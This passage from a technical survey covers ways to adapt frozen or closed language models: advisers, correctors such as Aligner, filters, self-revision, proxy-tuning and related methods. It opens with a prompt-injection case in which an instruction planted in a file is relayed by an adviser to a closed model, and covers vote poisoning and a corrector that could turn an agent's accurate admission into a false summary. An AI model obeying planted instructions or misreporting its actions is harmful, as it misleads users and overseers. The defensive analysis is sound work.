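An adviser can make this worse. If it reads the same file, it may repeat the planted instruction in its note, which the closed model has been told to follow. The copying that Asawa and colleagues saw on reasoning tasks suggests that the model would often comply. They also tested whether bad advice does damage by pairing GPT-5 mini with an adviser trained on review length and giving it mathematics, translation and code tasks, and its performance did not fall. But that advice was irrelevant rather than false, and a model that ignores irrelevant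 advice may still follow a plausible false instruction.

BBoxER's guarantee against poisoning concerns a different attack, in which someone corrupts the votes that decide which version wins during the search. The guarantee is also weak at realistic sizes. For 150 comparisons with a million voters each, corrupting one vote per comparison could have up to an 18% chance of changing the final result. With 10,000 voters each, the upper bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

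A deployer can reduce the danger by showing the adviser only the user's message, but the advice then cannot take the documents into account. The deployer can also restrict the adviser to a list of notes that a person has approved. A planted instruction could then make the adviser choose the wrong note, but not write a new one. Neither measure stops the frozen model from reading the planted text.

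## Correcting or blocking the answer after it is written

A component that acts after the frozen model has answered can read the answer, whereas an adviser has to predict how the model will go wrong. A corrector is a second model that rewrites the answer, and a filter decides only whether the user sees it. In self-revision, the frozen model criticises and rewrites its own answer. Suppose a pharmacy's assistant states a dose without quoting the leaflet. A corrector could add the quotation, self-revision would rely on the assistant to notice the omission, and a filter would replace the whole answer with a stock message.

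### How Aligner learns to correct

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known corrector in *Aligner*. They collected 27,000 questions, generated answers with open-weight models such as Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2, and had the answers revised. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, paid annotators 27% and Llama-2-70B-chat 7%. The rest may be original answers, since the annotators left an answer unchanged if it was good enough. This produced 50,000 triples of a question x, an original answer yₒ and a corrected answer y꜀.

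Training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the corrector μ reads the original answer as well as the question:

loss = − average of ln μ(y꜀ | yₒ, x)

The frozen model does not appear in this loss. The combined system's probability of producing y꜀ is a sum over every first answer the frozen model might give, so it is at least the term for yₒ, which is p(yₒ|x) · μ(y꜀|yₒ,x). The logarithm of that product is log p(yₒ|x) + log μ(y꜀|yₒ,x), and only the second term depends on the corrector. Lowering the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the combined system's probability of giving the corrected answer, without passing a gradient through the frozen model.

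Correcting is easier to learn than answering because the corrector can copy most of the text. Suppose a correction has 100 tokens, 90 of them copied. If the corrector gives each copied token a probability of 0.99 and each new one 0.3, its total loss is 12.9. A model that wrote the same text from the question alone, with a probability of 0.6 per token, would have a loss of 51.1. Ji and colleagues first train the corrector to copy, using a warm-up set in which the "correction" is the original answer unchanged. It then learns when to change the original. The warm-up improved results on two benchmarks, but they could not determine how large the warm-up set should be.

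*Aligners* (Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes similar correctors, developed independently, and represents a model's output as f(x) + θ₁T₁(x) + θ₂T₂(x) + …, where f is the content, each T is a style, such as politeness, and each θ is how strongly the model tends towards that style. A corrector that receives the output has to learn only one T. In a simulation, 500 examples were enough to learn the style but too few to learn f. The argument depends on alignment being a matter of style. A factual error is part of f, so the formula gives no reason to expect a small corrector to fix it.

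A corrector can return an answer that the frozen model never gives, so coverage does not limit it as it limits best-of-n. In the painkiller example, suppose the corrector leaves careful answers alone and turns 60% of curt answers and 70% of false ones into careful ones. The probability of a careful answer then rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.71, compared with 0.59 for best-of-4.

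### One correction from question to final answer

In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user asks GPT-4 for a clever way to insult someone's intelligence without openly offensive language. GPT-4 suggests "You certainly have an interesting perspective" and adds that it is always better to be kind. The software puts the question and answer into a template that asks for a more helpful and harmless version, and sends it to the 7-billion-parameter corrector, Aligner-7B. The corrector's version, which is the only one the user sees, keeps the advice about respect and kindness, drops the insult, and recommends expressing disagreement constructively.

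A judge looking for harm would prefer the correction, but it no longer gives the user what they asked for, and many deployers would have been content with the original. In another example, GPT-4 refuses in one sentence to list brothels in Tokyo. Aligner-13B expands the refusal into a paragraph that is hardly more useful. It warns about sex with minors, whom the user had not mentioned, and suggests joining a community group.

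### Results on eleven models

Ji and colleagues tested the same correctors on eleven models from around 2023. They reached GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 through APIs, and none of the original answers in the training data came from these three. The main tests used 700 questions each from BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, two collections of mostly dangerous requests. GPT-4 compared each answer before and after correction, and human annotators checked its judgments. The score is wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons, so +26% could mean 50% wins, 24% losses and 26% ties. TruthfulQA, in the last column, contains questions that invite common falsehoods.

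| Frozen model, with Aligner-7B | BeaverTails, helpful | BeaverTails, harmless | HarmfulQA, helpful | HarmfulQA, harmless | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +18.6% | +25.8% | +16.3% | +28.0% | −1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | +9.3% | +9.3% | +8.4% | +7.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 2 | +58.4% | +30.3% | +69.4% | +42.1% | +2.0% |
| Beaver-7B | +21.9% | +12.0% | +8.9% | +6.0% | +10.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | +34.9% | +47.0% | +38.2% | +70.7% | +11.8% |
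| Vicuna-7B | +26.4% | +15.9% | +12.0% | +29.3% | +2.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | +37.6% | +16.6% | +21.9% | +18.9% | +2.7% |
| Vicuna-33B | +51.0% | +55.9% | −1.0% | +33.6% | +3.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | +19.9% | +7.4% | −5.7% | +22.1% | +1.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | +20.1% | +10.3% | +15.5% | +28.6% | +1.7% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | +5.2% | +2.4% | −6.6% | +4.1% | +9.1% |

The average gain in helpfulness on these two question sets is 21.9%. The paper's abstract gives 68.9%, which matches the average over two other tests, of empathy and of dialogue summaries. The corrector made Alpaca, which had no safety training, much safer, but barely changed the safety of Llama-2-70B-chat, which already had a good deal of safety training. Claude 2's large gains may be partly due to length, because correction more than tripled the average length of its answers. Length cannot explain all the gains, though, because correction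 made Llama-2-70B-chat's answers about a quarter shorter.

GPT-4 wrote much of the corrector's training data and also judged the answers, which might have favoured the corrector. But human judges who did not know which answer was which largely agreed with GPT-4. When the 2-billion-parameter corrector revised GPT-4's answers, the human judges' ratings showed gains of 25.4% in harmlessness and 14.0% in helpfulness, compared with 29.2% and 12.5% in GPT-4's ratings.

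Ji and colleagues also compared Aligner with fine-tuning, on the open-weight Alpaca-7B. Judges preferred the corrected answers to those of a supervised fine-tuned version by a net 23.1% for helpfulness and 0.4% for harmlessness. But the corrected answers came from two models working together and the fine-tuned answers from only one. The fine-tuned version was also trained with a learning rate 20 times lower than the corrector's, so it may have been undertrained.

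### Inspectors that decide when to intervene

Ngweta and colleagues train separate correctors for ethics, factual accuracy and helpfulness. They generate the training data without human corrections, by giving Falcon-40B, an open-weight model, a list of principles and five worked examples. The model writes a bad answer and a better one for each question, producing over 100,000 triples for each goal.

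Each corrector has an inspector, a small classifier that scores an answer from 0 to 1. The software applies a corrector only if its inspector gives a score below 0.5, starting with the goal that has the lowest average score. Suppose an answer scores 0.8 for ethics, 0.4 for accuracy and 0.3 for helpfulness, and the helpfulness corrector goes first. If the revised answer scores 0.6 for accuracy, the software skips the accuracy corrector. Correctors can also conflict. In a simulation with two conflicting styles, the software alternated between them, and neither style had passed its inspector's check when it stopped after five steps.

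Ngweta and colleagues built correctors on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and used inspectors to decide when to apply them. On their own test questions, GPT-4 preferred Llama-2-70B's corrected answers to its uncorrected ones 83% of the time, and to its answers corrected by Ji and colleagues' Aligner 65% of the time. On BeaverTails, GPT-4 preferred them to the Aligner-corrected answers 39% of the time. Each corrector did better on questions like those in its own training data, so deployers probably need to train a corrector on examples of their own rules.

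As expected from the formula, the factual correctors were weak. When applied to every answer from Llama-2-70B, the Phi-2 corrector beat the original answer 52% of the time, and the one built on GPT-2 Large did so only 44% of the time. Ngweta and colleagues say that correcting false statements may need more powerful models. They tested only open-weight models.

### Later correctors, and correction during generation

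*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects the answer one sentence at a time, whereas Aligner corrects it only once it is complete. The frozen model writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the frozen model continues from the corrected text. An early correction can therefore affect the rest of the answer, which matters when a mathematical solution has several steps. An 8-billion-parameter corrector raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's accuracy in mathematics by 3.5%.

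The safety results depended heavily on how many sentences the corrector handled. With a 2-billion-parameter corrector on Llama-2-70B-chat, seven rounds gave the net gains reported in the abstract, 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness. After ten rounds, the gains had shrunk to 9.9% and 22.2%. Lou and colleagues attribute the fall in helpfulness to answers becoming too long.

They tested only open-weight models, and the method needs a frozen model that will continue a prefilled answer, which the newest Claude and Gemini models will not do. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) also acts during generation. It uses a separate alignment module that works token by token so that the first words appear sooner.

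The best evidence on recent closed models concerns clarity, not safety. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied agents, models that carry out a task in many steps and then report to the person who asked for it. A report fails if that person cannot understand it from what they have seen, if it does not answer the request, or if it is in the wrong language. Many reports failed because they used file names and labels that only the agent had seen. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model given a prompt but no special training, corrected the reports.

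| Share of reports that fail | Original | Requirements added to the agent's prompt | Rewritten by DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 52% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | 53% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | – | 13% |

Another model decided which reports failed, but five people who judged 83 pairs blind found a similar drop, from 52% to 32%. The middle column makes this study useful to a deployer because it shows that one extra message, without a second model, achieved more than half of the corrector's gain, and about three-quarters of it for Claude Opus 5.

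### Self-revision

Self-revision needs no training and no second model, but it requires two more calls to the frozen model, one for a critique and one for a revision. At the $0.014 per answer used above, these calls would add at least $0.028 to each query, compared with a guess of $0.001 for a small corrector.

Ji and colleagues compared Aligner-7B with two ways of prompting a model to revise its own answers. On GPT-4, self-critique improved helpfulness more than Aligner-7B did (26.6% against 17.5%) but improved harmlessness less (15.3% against 26.9%). On Beaver-7B, self-critique made the answers more harmful. A capable model may be better than a separate corrector at making its own answers helpful, but a corrector can apply a standard that the model does not.

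Self-revision can also raise a model's score by fixing the format of its answers without improving its reasoning. Suppose grading software marks 60 of a model's 100 answers correct, and 68 after revision. If seven of the eight additional answers were already right but in a format the software could not read, revision improved the reasoning on only one question. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates format repair from better reasoning in this way and finds that format repair accounts for most of the apparent gain in models of up to 12 billion parameters. It provisionally reports the same for one much larger model.

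Weak models may also revise by deleting text. In *Beyond Refusal* (2026), an editing loop rewrote passages from which a reader could infer sensitive information. It reduced such leaks by 34.6% on average, but also reduced usefulness by 9.8%. Llama-3.3-70B reduced leaks by cutting its answers from 1,479 characters to 394. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that GPT-5's answers grew by 110 characters on average because it replaced the sensitive passages with more careful ones.

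### Filters that only block

A filter can miss a harmful answer or block a good one, but it cannot introduce an error into an answer. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested Llama Guard 4, an open-weight filter from Meta with 12 billion parameters, on 100 harmful exchanges in each of 11 categories. The filter caught 70% of them on average, and between 42% and 87% depending on the category.

It makes fewer wrongful refusals. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports 93.2% accuracy on PHTest, a set of harmless requests that look suspicious, which means it wrongly flagged about 7% of them. PHTest contains prompts without answers, so the two error rates do not describe quite the same task. Qwen3Guard, a rival, caught about 95% of the harmful exchanges in its strict setting. In another test, it raised more false alarms as harmless text contained more suspicious phrases.

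How often a filter wrongly flags harmless answers depends on what users ask about. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), the older Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.07% of answers to plainly harmless questions, such as school mathematics. *PGuard* (2026) describes a filter that blocked 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless answers from real use, depending on the version. Even at that rate, most blocked answers can be harmless. Suppose a service gives a million answers, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 70% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 2.5% of the rest. It blocks 700 harmful answers and about 25,000 harmless ones, so 97% of the blocked answers are harmless. The deployer could send flagged answers to a corrector instead of blocking them, so that false alarms do less harm.

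Judging an answer can be harder than judging a prompt. With models of the same size, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports scores out of 100 on one benchmark of 95.9 for spotting harmful prompts and 71.9 for spotting harmful answers. The harmful prompts in that benchmark are often obvious, while the harmful answers are easy to overlook. Filters also usually have to decide quickly, with much less computation than the model they check. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no external filter can be both efficient and complete for every possible model. Filters can still be useful, but a deployer should not treat a filter's approval as proof that an answer is safe.

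### When a corrector spoils good answers

A corrector is usually weaker than the model whose work it edits. It may fail to understand a good answer and replace it with a worse one. Whether it helps overall depends on how good the answers already are. If a share a of answers is acceptable, and the corrector repairs a share f of the bad ones and spoils a share b of the good ones, then

net gain = (1 − a) · f − a · b

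A corrector that fixes half of unacceptable answers (f = 0.5) and spoils 5% of acceptable ones (b = 0.05) raises the share of acceptable answers by 11.5 percentage points when that share starts at 70%, but lowers it by 3.4 points when it starts at 97%. The break-even point is about 91%, so a corrector that improves answers overall can start making them worse when the provider releases a better model.

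The Aligner results fit this pattern. Aligner-7B raised TruthfulQA scores for most of the weaker models but slightly lowered GPT-4's. It raised Llama-2-7B-chat's math score by 12.8% and GPT-4's by 0.1%. More capable correctors may do less damage, but they still sometimes change good text. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) finds that recent models often change more code than a minimal fix requires.

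An inspector helps by keeping most good answers away from the corrector. If it sends the corrector 80% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones, f falls to 0.4 and b to 0.005, and the break-even point rises to about 99%. A deployer can estimate all these quantities by having people compare a few hundred answers before and after correction.

### Where the added knowledge comes from

Ji and colleagues present Aligner as a weak model improving a strong one, but they trained the weak model on corrections written by GPT-4, so its improvements to Alpaca's answers may partly reflect GPT-4's knowledge. Lou and colleagues also used GPT-4 and other large models to write corrections. When large models write the corrections, the gain is better evidence of what a small model can learn from a large one than of what the frozen model could already do.

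Ji and colleagues partly answer this objection. They told GPT-4 to make as few changes as possible and add no outside information, which should have limited how much knowledge the corrections contained. People also wrote more than a quarter of the corrections. GPT-4's corrections could not easily supply knowledge that GPT-4 itself lacked, yet the harmlessness of its own answers still rose by more than 25%. The objection is therefore stronger for weak frozen models and factual tasks than for refusals and tone.

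The source of the improvement matters to anyone who claims that the frozen model already had the ability and needed only slight help to use it, though it may not matter to a deployer who only wants better answers. Testing the corrector alone on the same questions would help identify the source, as would testing a placebo corrector that rewrites answers without having learned the intended corrections.

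### Actions, delay and streaming

A corrector edits an agent's text, but the agent may already have acted. If an assistant has emailed a customer's records to the wrong address, rewriting its report will not bring them back. The rewrite could make matters worse by replacing an awkward but accurate admission with a smooth but false summary. Jiang and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the corrector the full record of the agent's work, and factual errors fell from 0.73 to 0.54 per report. To prevent the action itself, the deployer has to check each step before the software carries it out.

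Correction also adds delay. If a model writes 50 tokens per second, Aligner can't start correcting a 500-token answer for ten seconds. When each sentence is corrected separately, as in Stream Aligner, the wait for a 25-token sentence is about half a second plus the time to correct it. In Lou and colleagues' tests, Aligner took ten times as long as Stream Aligner to show its first token.

Some filters, including PGuard, check the text while the model is still writing it, so they can stop an answer partway without holding all of it back. The user may already have read the beginning, though, and one sentence may be enough to break a rule such as never commenting on a named share. The deployer therefore has to choose between showing words early and checking them first.

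## Shifting token probabilities with small tuned models

Correctors and filters work on text that the frozen model has already written. A customer with access to the model's next-token probabilities can act earlier, by changing them before the software draws each token. One way to choose the changes is to fine-tune a small open-weight model, measure how tuning changed its probabilities, and apply the same change to the large model's probabilities.

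### The calculation

Let L(t) be the large model's probability for a token t, given the prompt and the answer so far. Let S⁻(t) and S⁺(t) be the small model's probabilities for that token before and after tuning. For every token, the software computes

ln L(t) + α · ( ln S⁺(t) − ln S⁻(t) )

and then rescales the results into probabilities that sum to one. The number α sets the strength of the change and is usually 1. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so at α = 1 the software multiplies L(t) by S⁺(t)/S⁻(t).

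Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant whether a painkiller is safe with alcohol, and only three tokens can come next.

| Next token | Large model | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Factor | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Check | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| No | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Tuning doubled the small model's probability of "Check" (as in "Check the leaflet") and cut that of "Yes" by more than half. It left that of "No" unchanged, a factor of 1, so the final probability of "No" rises slightly only because the three products sum to 0.94 and are divided by that sum. With α = 0.5, "Check" would get 0.47, and with α = 2 it would get 0.86.

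The small models are meant to supply the behaviour and the large model the knowledge. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model favours places as answers but can't identify the right one. The large pretrained model has learned where he was born but may give his year of birth instead. The factor from the small models favours places over years, and the large model's own probabilities then favour the right city.

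### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues call the method emulated fine-tuning and derive it from the tilted distribution p∗. As in DPO, we can work out an answer's reward from how much more probable tuning made it, so a small model and its tuned version contain an implicit reward for every answer y. Tilting the large model by that reward gives

L(y|x) · S⁺(y|x) / S⁻(y|x) / Z(x)

This is the result we would get by fine-tuning the large model to maximize the small model's implicit reward with the same penalty. Fine-tuning the large model on the same data could give a different result, because a larger model can learn things from the data that a small one cannot.

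The software cannot compute Z(x), so it rescales the probabilities at every token instead, which ignores how good the possible continuations are. Suppose the large model gives two first tokens, A and B, a probability of 0.5 each, and tuning left the small model's probabilities for both unchanged. After B, tuning also changes nothing. After A, it triples the small model's probability of a good continuation and halves that of a bad one, and the large model gives these continuations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The whole-answer formula gives A a weight of 0.5 · (0.6 · 3 + 0.4 · 0.5) = 1 and B a weight of 0.5, so A should come first two-thirds of the time. With rescaling at every token, A comes first only half the time.

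Mitchell and colleagues tested the open-weight model families Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon. The small models had 7 billion parameters and the large pretrained ones 65 to 180 billion. GPT-4 judged answers to 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Adding a small model's tuning to a large pretrained model mostly improved factual accuracy, while adding a large model's tuning to a small pretrained model mostly improved helpfulness. These results support the view that facts come from pretraining, but they also suggest that a small model's tuning does not capture everything a large model gains from tuning.

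On average, the large pretrained model with small-scale tuning achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from the small tuned model to the large tuned one. The gap recovered is a different measure because it starts from the large untuned model. Suppose the large model scores 40 untuned and 70 tuned, the small tuned model scores 60, and the combination scores 67. Mitchell and colleagues' scale gives 7/10, or 70%, while the gap recovered is 27/30, or 90%. In the Llama 1 family, the top of the scale is also not a matched fine-tuned baseline, since the largest tuned version available had 33 billion parameters and the large pretrained model had 65 billion.

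The factual scores depend heavily on GPT-4. On 100 answers, GPT-4 and crowdworkers agreed only 61% of the time about whether an answer contained any error (chance agreement would be about 50%). Mitchell and colleagues checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

Token probabilities are shifted while the model is answering, so a deployer can adjust the shift without retraining. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one small model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then mixed the two shifts in different proportions. This produced a smooth range of compromises between the two goals, and using a 70-billion-parameter pretrained model improved the whole range.

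The method runs faster if the small tuned model writes several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. On the Reddit questions, this raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second, compared with 9.3 for the tuned 70-billion-parameter model alone. This speedup is possible only if the large model can score text that another model has written.

### Proxy-tuning and its matched comparison

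Liu and colleagues use the same formula in proxy-tuning, but they measure how much of the gap between the pretrained and tuned large models it closes. They steered the pretrained Llama-2-70B with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version, and compared the result with Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat. All scores in the table are percentages. ToxiGen measures toxic continuations, so lower is better.

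| Test | 70B pretrained | 7B chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended instructions) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM (school arithmetic) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

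The last column averages 87.3%, slightly less than the 88.1% that Liu and colleagues report. Rounding in the published scores can explain only about a third of the difference, but the difference is too small to matter. Capping the last result at 100% would lower the average to 83%.

With the 7-billion-parameter chat model's scores in place of the proxy-tuned scores, the same formula shows that the small model alone "recovers" 76% of the gap. The large model therefore adds only about 11 points to the average. On arithmetic, where its size should help, the combination covers less than a third of the distance between the small chat model and the large one. The 88% figure for gap recovered describes the scores accurately, but it is a poor measure of how well the large model's abilities survive the procedure.

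The low starting scores also make the gap look larger. Liu and colleagues gave the pretrained models no worked examples, so these models often failed to address the question. A prompt such as URIAL would probably have raised those scores and left a smaller gap for proxy-tuning to close.

A second experiment matches the models more closely, because Liu and colleagues did all the fine-tuning themselves. They trained Llama 2 models of each size on the same examples, about 88,000 trivia questions and 7,500 arithmetic problems.

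| Test | 70B pretrained | 7B tuned alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B tuned | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% |
| GSM | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% |

The average is 87% again, but here the small tuned model alone reaches only 56%, so the large model contributes much more. This is the best evidence that the method works as intended. It works especially well for trivia, where the large model has the facts and the small one has learned the format.

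Proxy-tuning works much less well for code. With Code Llama, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta trained further on code, proxy-tuning recovered only about 30% of the gap at 70 billion parameters. On one of the two coding tests, the proxy-tuned large model scored 50.6%, lower than the small code model's 53.6%. The large general model had not been trained on the extra code, and proxy-tuning could transfer only what the small models had learned from it.

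Liu and colleagues also examined which tokens the method changes. In arithmetic, it shifted probabilities more than twice as much on the left-hand side of equations, where the model sets up the reasoning, as on the right-hand side, where it states the result. On TruthfulQA, the tokens whose probability rose most belonged to phrases such as "is a common myth". Proxy-tuned answers there were true more often than those of Llama-2-70B-chat (92.3% against 85.8%). Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning may damage some of a model's knowledge, but the proxy-tuned model's caution may also explain part of the difference. As α rose from 0.2 to 2, its answers became steadily more truthful but, beyond 0.4, less informative, perhaps because it declined to answer more often.

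The method changed the most probable token at only 14% to 25% of positions, mostly near the start of an answer. But applying it to only the first few tokens did not work well, because the pretrained model then tended to repeat itself endlessly.

### What five probabilities allowed on GPT-3.5

Liu and colleagues also tested a closed model, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its API returned log-probabilities for only the five most probable tokens and could not continue a partly written answer. They could therefore change only one token per request, so they used multiple-choice questions whose answer is A, B, C or D. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 divide text into tokens differently, but both have a token for each of these letters.

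Liu and colleagues aimed to update GPT-3.5's knowledge. Their 3,531 questions were about news from June 2022 to December 2023, while OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of the model's training data. For each question, they retrieved ten news articles and continued the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on them. Llama's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 37.2%. Applying the change in Llama's token probabilities to GPT-3.5 raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, or about 80 more correct answers. Liu and colleagues dropped the 1.8% of questions for which none of the four answer letters was among the five tokens.

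The gain is statistically significant, and it is notable that two models much weaker than GPT-3.5 could improve it at all. But the researchers found the articles by searching for the test questions, so the small model's training data was unusually relevant. A customer with those articles could also have put them in GPT-3.5's prompt, which would be a natural comparison. There was no fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to compare with either, so we can't tell what share of the improvement from direct fine-tuning the 2.3 points represent.

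The top five token probabilities are enough for a choice among four letters, but not for free text, because the software can only reorder the tokens it receives and cannot promote one from outside the top five. In the arithmetic experiment on open models, proxy-tuning made the model put four hash signs before its final answer in over 99% of cases, a format that the pretrained model would almost never have produced. The token for those hash signs would usually have been missing from the top five.

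### The Plugin model

Proxy-tuning trains the small model without regard to the large model it will steer. In *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead train the small model with the closed model's probabilities as an input. They call the combination the Plugin model. ("Logits" are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.)

Hiranandani and colleagues treat adaptation as a problem of noisy labels. In this framing, the deployer's own texts show the correct next token, while the closed model learned from data in which some correct tokens had been swapped for others. If we knew how often each token had replaced every other token, we could correct the model's predictions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that would require a table of ten billion entries. They keep only the table's diagonal, one number per token, and use a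 small language model to predict these numbers from the preceding text.

The combined probability of a token is

p(t) = b(t) · r(t) / (sum of b · r over all tokens)

where b is the closed model's probability and r the small model's. If b is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and r is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the result is 0.38, 0.56 and 0.06. Suppose the deployer's text continues with the second token. Training then raises the small model's score for that token in proportion to 1 − 0.56 = 0.44, and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.38 and 0.06. If the closed model already predicts the right token confidently, almost nothing changes, so the small model mainly learns where the closed one goes wrong. The gradient stays within the small model, but training needs the closed model's probabilities at every position of every example.

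The label-noise analogy motivates this formula but does not fully justify it. Each row of the table of swaps must sum to one, so a table with entries only on the diagonal would have a one in every row, which means no noise. The small model is better understood as learning a correction factor, much like S⁺/S⁻ in proxy-tuning. Hiranandani and colleagues also prove that the estimate of this factor improves with more training tokens, assuming that some setting of the small model's parameters describes the factor correctly.

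They tested the method on GPT-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, which they treated as closed. The tasks were to turn structured data into text (E2E and WebNLG), write a sentence containing given words (CommonGen), and write product descriptions in Adidas's style. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's BLEU scores, which measure how closely the wording matches reference texts on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Model alone | Best prompt with 1 or 3 examples | Small model alone | Average of both models | Plugin |
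|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | 0.323 | 0.353 | 0.245 | 0.352 | 0.369 |
| WebNLG | 0.145 | 0.217 | 0.128 | 0.192 | 0.254 |
| CommonGen | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.179 | 0.267 |
| Adidas | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.051 | 0.036 | 0.061 |

The Plugin beat both of its component models on all four tasks, whereas proxy-tuning did not do so on code. The Adidas result is uncertain because the Plugin's lead over the small model alone is smaller than the variation between training runs. On E2E, with the smallest GPT-2 model as the starting model, the small model alone scored higher than the Plugin (0.238 against 0.186), so a weak starting model can hurt performance.

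Doing well on these tasks depends on matching a house style, and none tests safety or resistance to pressure. Llama-3.1-8B is a pretrained model, and random examples in a prompt may not guide it well, so a current chat model with careful instructions would be a stronger baseline. Hiranandani and colleagues say the Plugin is not an alternative to fine-tuning, and compare it with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters, only in an appendix.

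They mainly ask providers to return token probabilities. They argue that this would be a compromise, since companies could keep their weights secret and customers could keep their training data private. Liu and colleagues made a similar appeal in 2024. Providers have since withdrawn probabilities from many of their models.

### The cost of one step per token

Even with full probabilities, a customer would need to send a separate request for each token, because the software has to obtain the probabilities, change them, draw a token and add it to the answer before requesting the next. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, the 500 requests would contain about 625,000 input tokens. At the prices used earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, which does not offer full probabilities, the answer would cost about $2.51 instead of $0.014. If the provider charged its cached rate for all the input,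 the answer would still cost about $0.13.

Proxy-tuning adds modest overhead on the customer's own hardware. Liu and colleagues found that running a 70-billion-parameter model with proxy-tuning took about 1.5 times as long as running a directly tuned one when the large and small models ran one after another, and about as long when they ran in parallel on separate processors.

*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reduces the number of queries to the large model during training. It builds on consistent proxy tuning, a 2024 method that, like the Plugin, trains the small model together with the large model's outputs and queries the large model throughout. The paper proposes replacing most of these queries with predictions from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an output from similar inputs in its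 training data and also estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

The software first queries the large model on about 1% of the training examples, chosen to differ from each other. The Gaussian process uses those outputs to predict the large model's outputs on the rest. Where the uncertainty of a prediction exceeds a threshold, the software queries the large model instead. Xie and colleagues report that accuracy on classification and question-answering tasks rose from 55.92% to 86.85% with 1.38% of the queries that consistent proxy tuning needs.

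The substitute is used only in training. To answer a user, the software still adds the tuned small model's change to the outputs of the large model itself, so the method reduces the cost of probability access but still requires it. The main experiments used open models treated as closed. A small tuned model may do well on such tasks by itself, as in Liu and colleagues' results, so the rise in accuracy does not show how much the large model contributed.

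### Translating between vocabularies

The formula compares probabilities token by token, so all the models must divide text the same way. If the large model has a single token for "ibuprofen" and the small ones split it into "ibu" and "profen", the software has no factor to apply to the large model's token. Most small open models therefore cannot steer a large model from another family.

*ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gets round this by translating tokens through text. It aims to restore refusals in models that lost them through fine-tuning on medicine, finance or another specialty. At each step, it takes the 50 most probable next tokens from a small safe model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, turns each into text, and converts that text into the specialist model's tokens. It drops any that become more than one token, about 12% of them when the models come from different families.

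For the remaining tokens, the software averages the two models' probabilities instead of multiplying by a ratio, so it needs no untuned version of the small model. Suppose the safe model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "I" (as in "I cannot help") and 0.1 to "Sure", while the specialist assigns them 0.1 and 0.7. With equal weights, the averages are 0.45 and 0.40, so "I" becomes more likely than "Sure". The software usually mixes the probabilities only for the first six tokens of each of three alternative openings. The specialist then completes all three answers alone, and a small judge picks the safest.

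AlignBeam raised the average refusal rate of five models on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 38.1% to 91.5%. Accuracy on medical and mathematical tasks fell by only 0.4 points in a setting that needs less computation and uses one opening. The table compares AlignBeam with simpler methods on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. The figures are percentages of requests refused, and the software detects refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

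| Method | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: HarmBench | Harmless: OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless: JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
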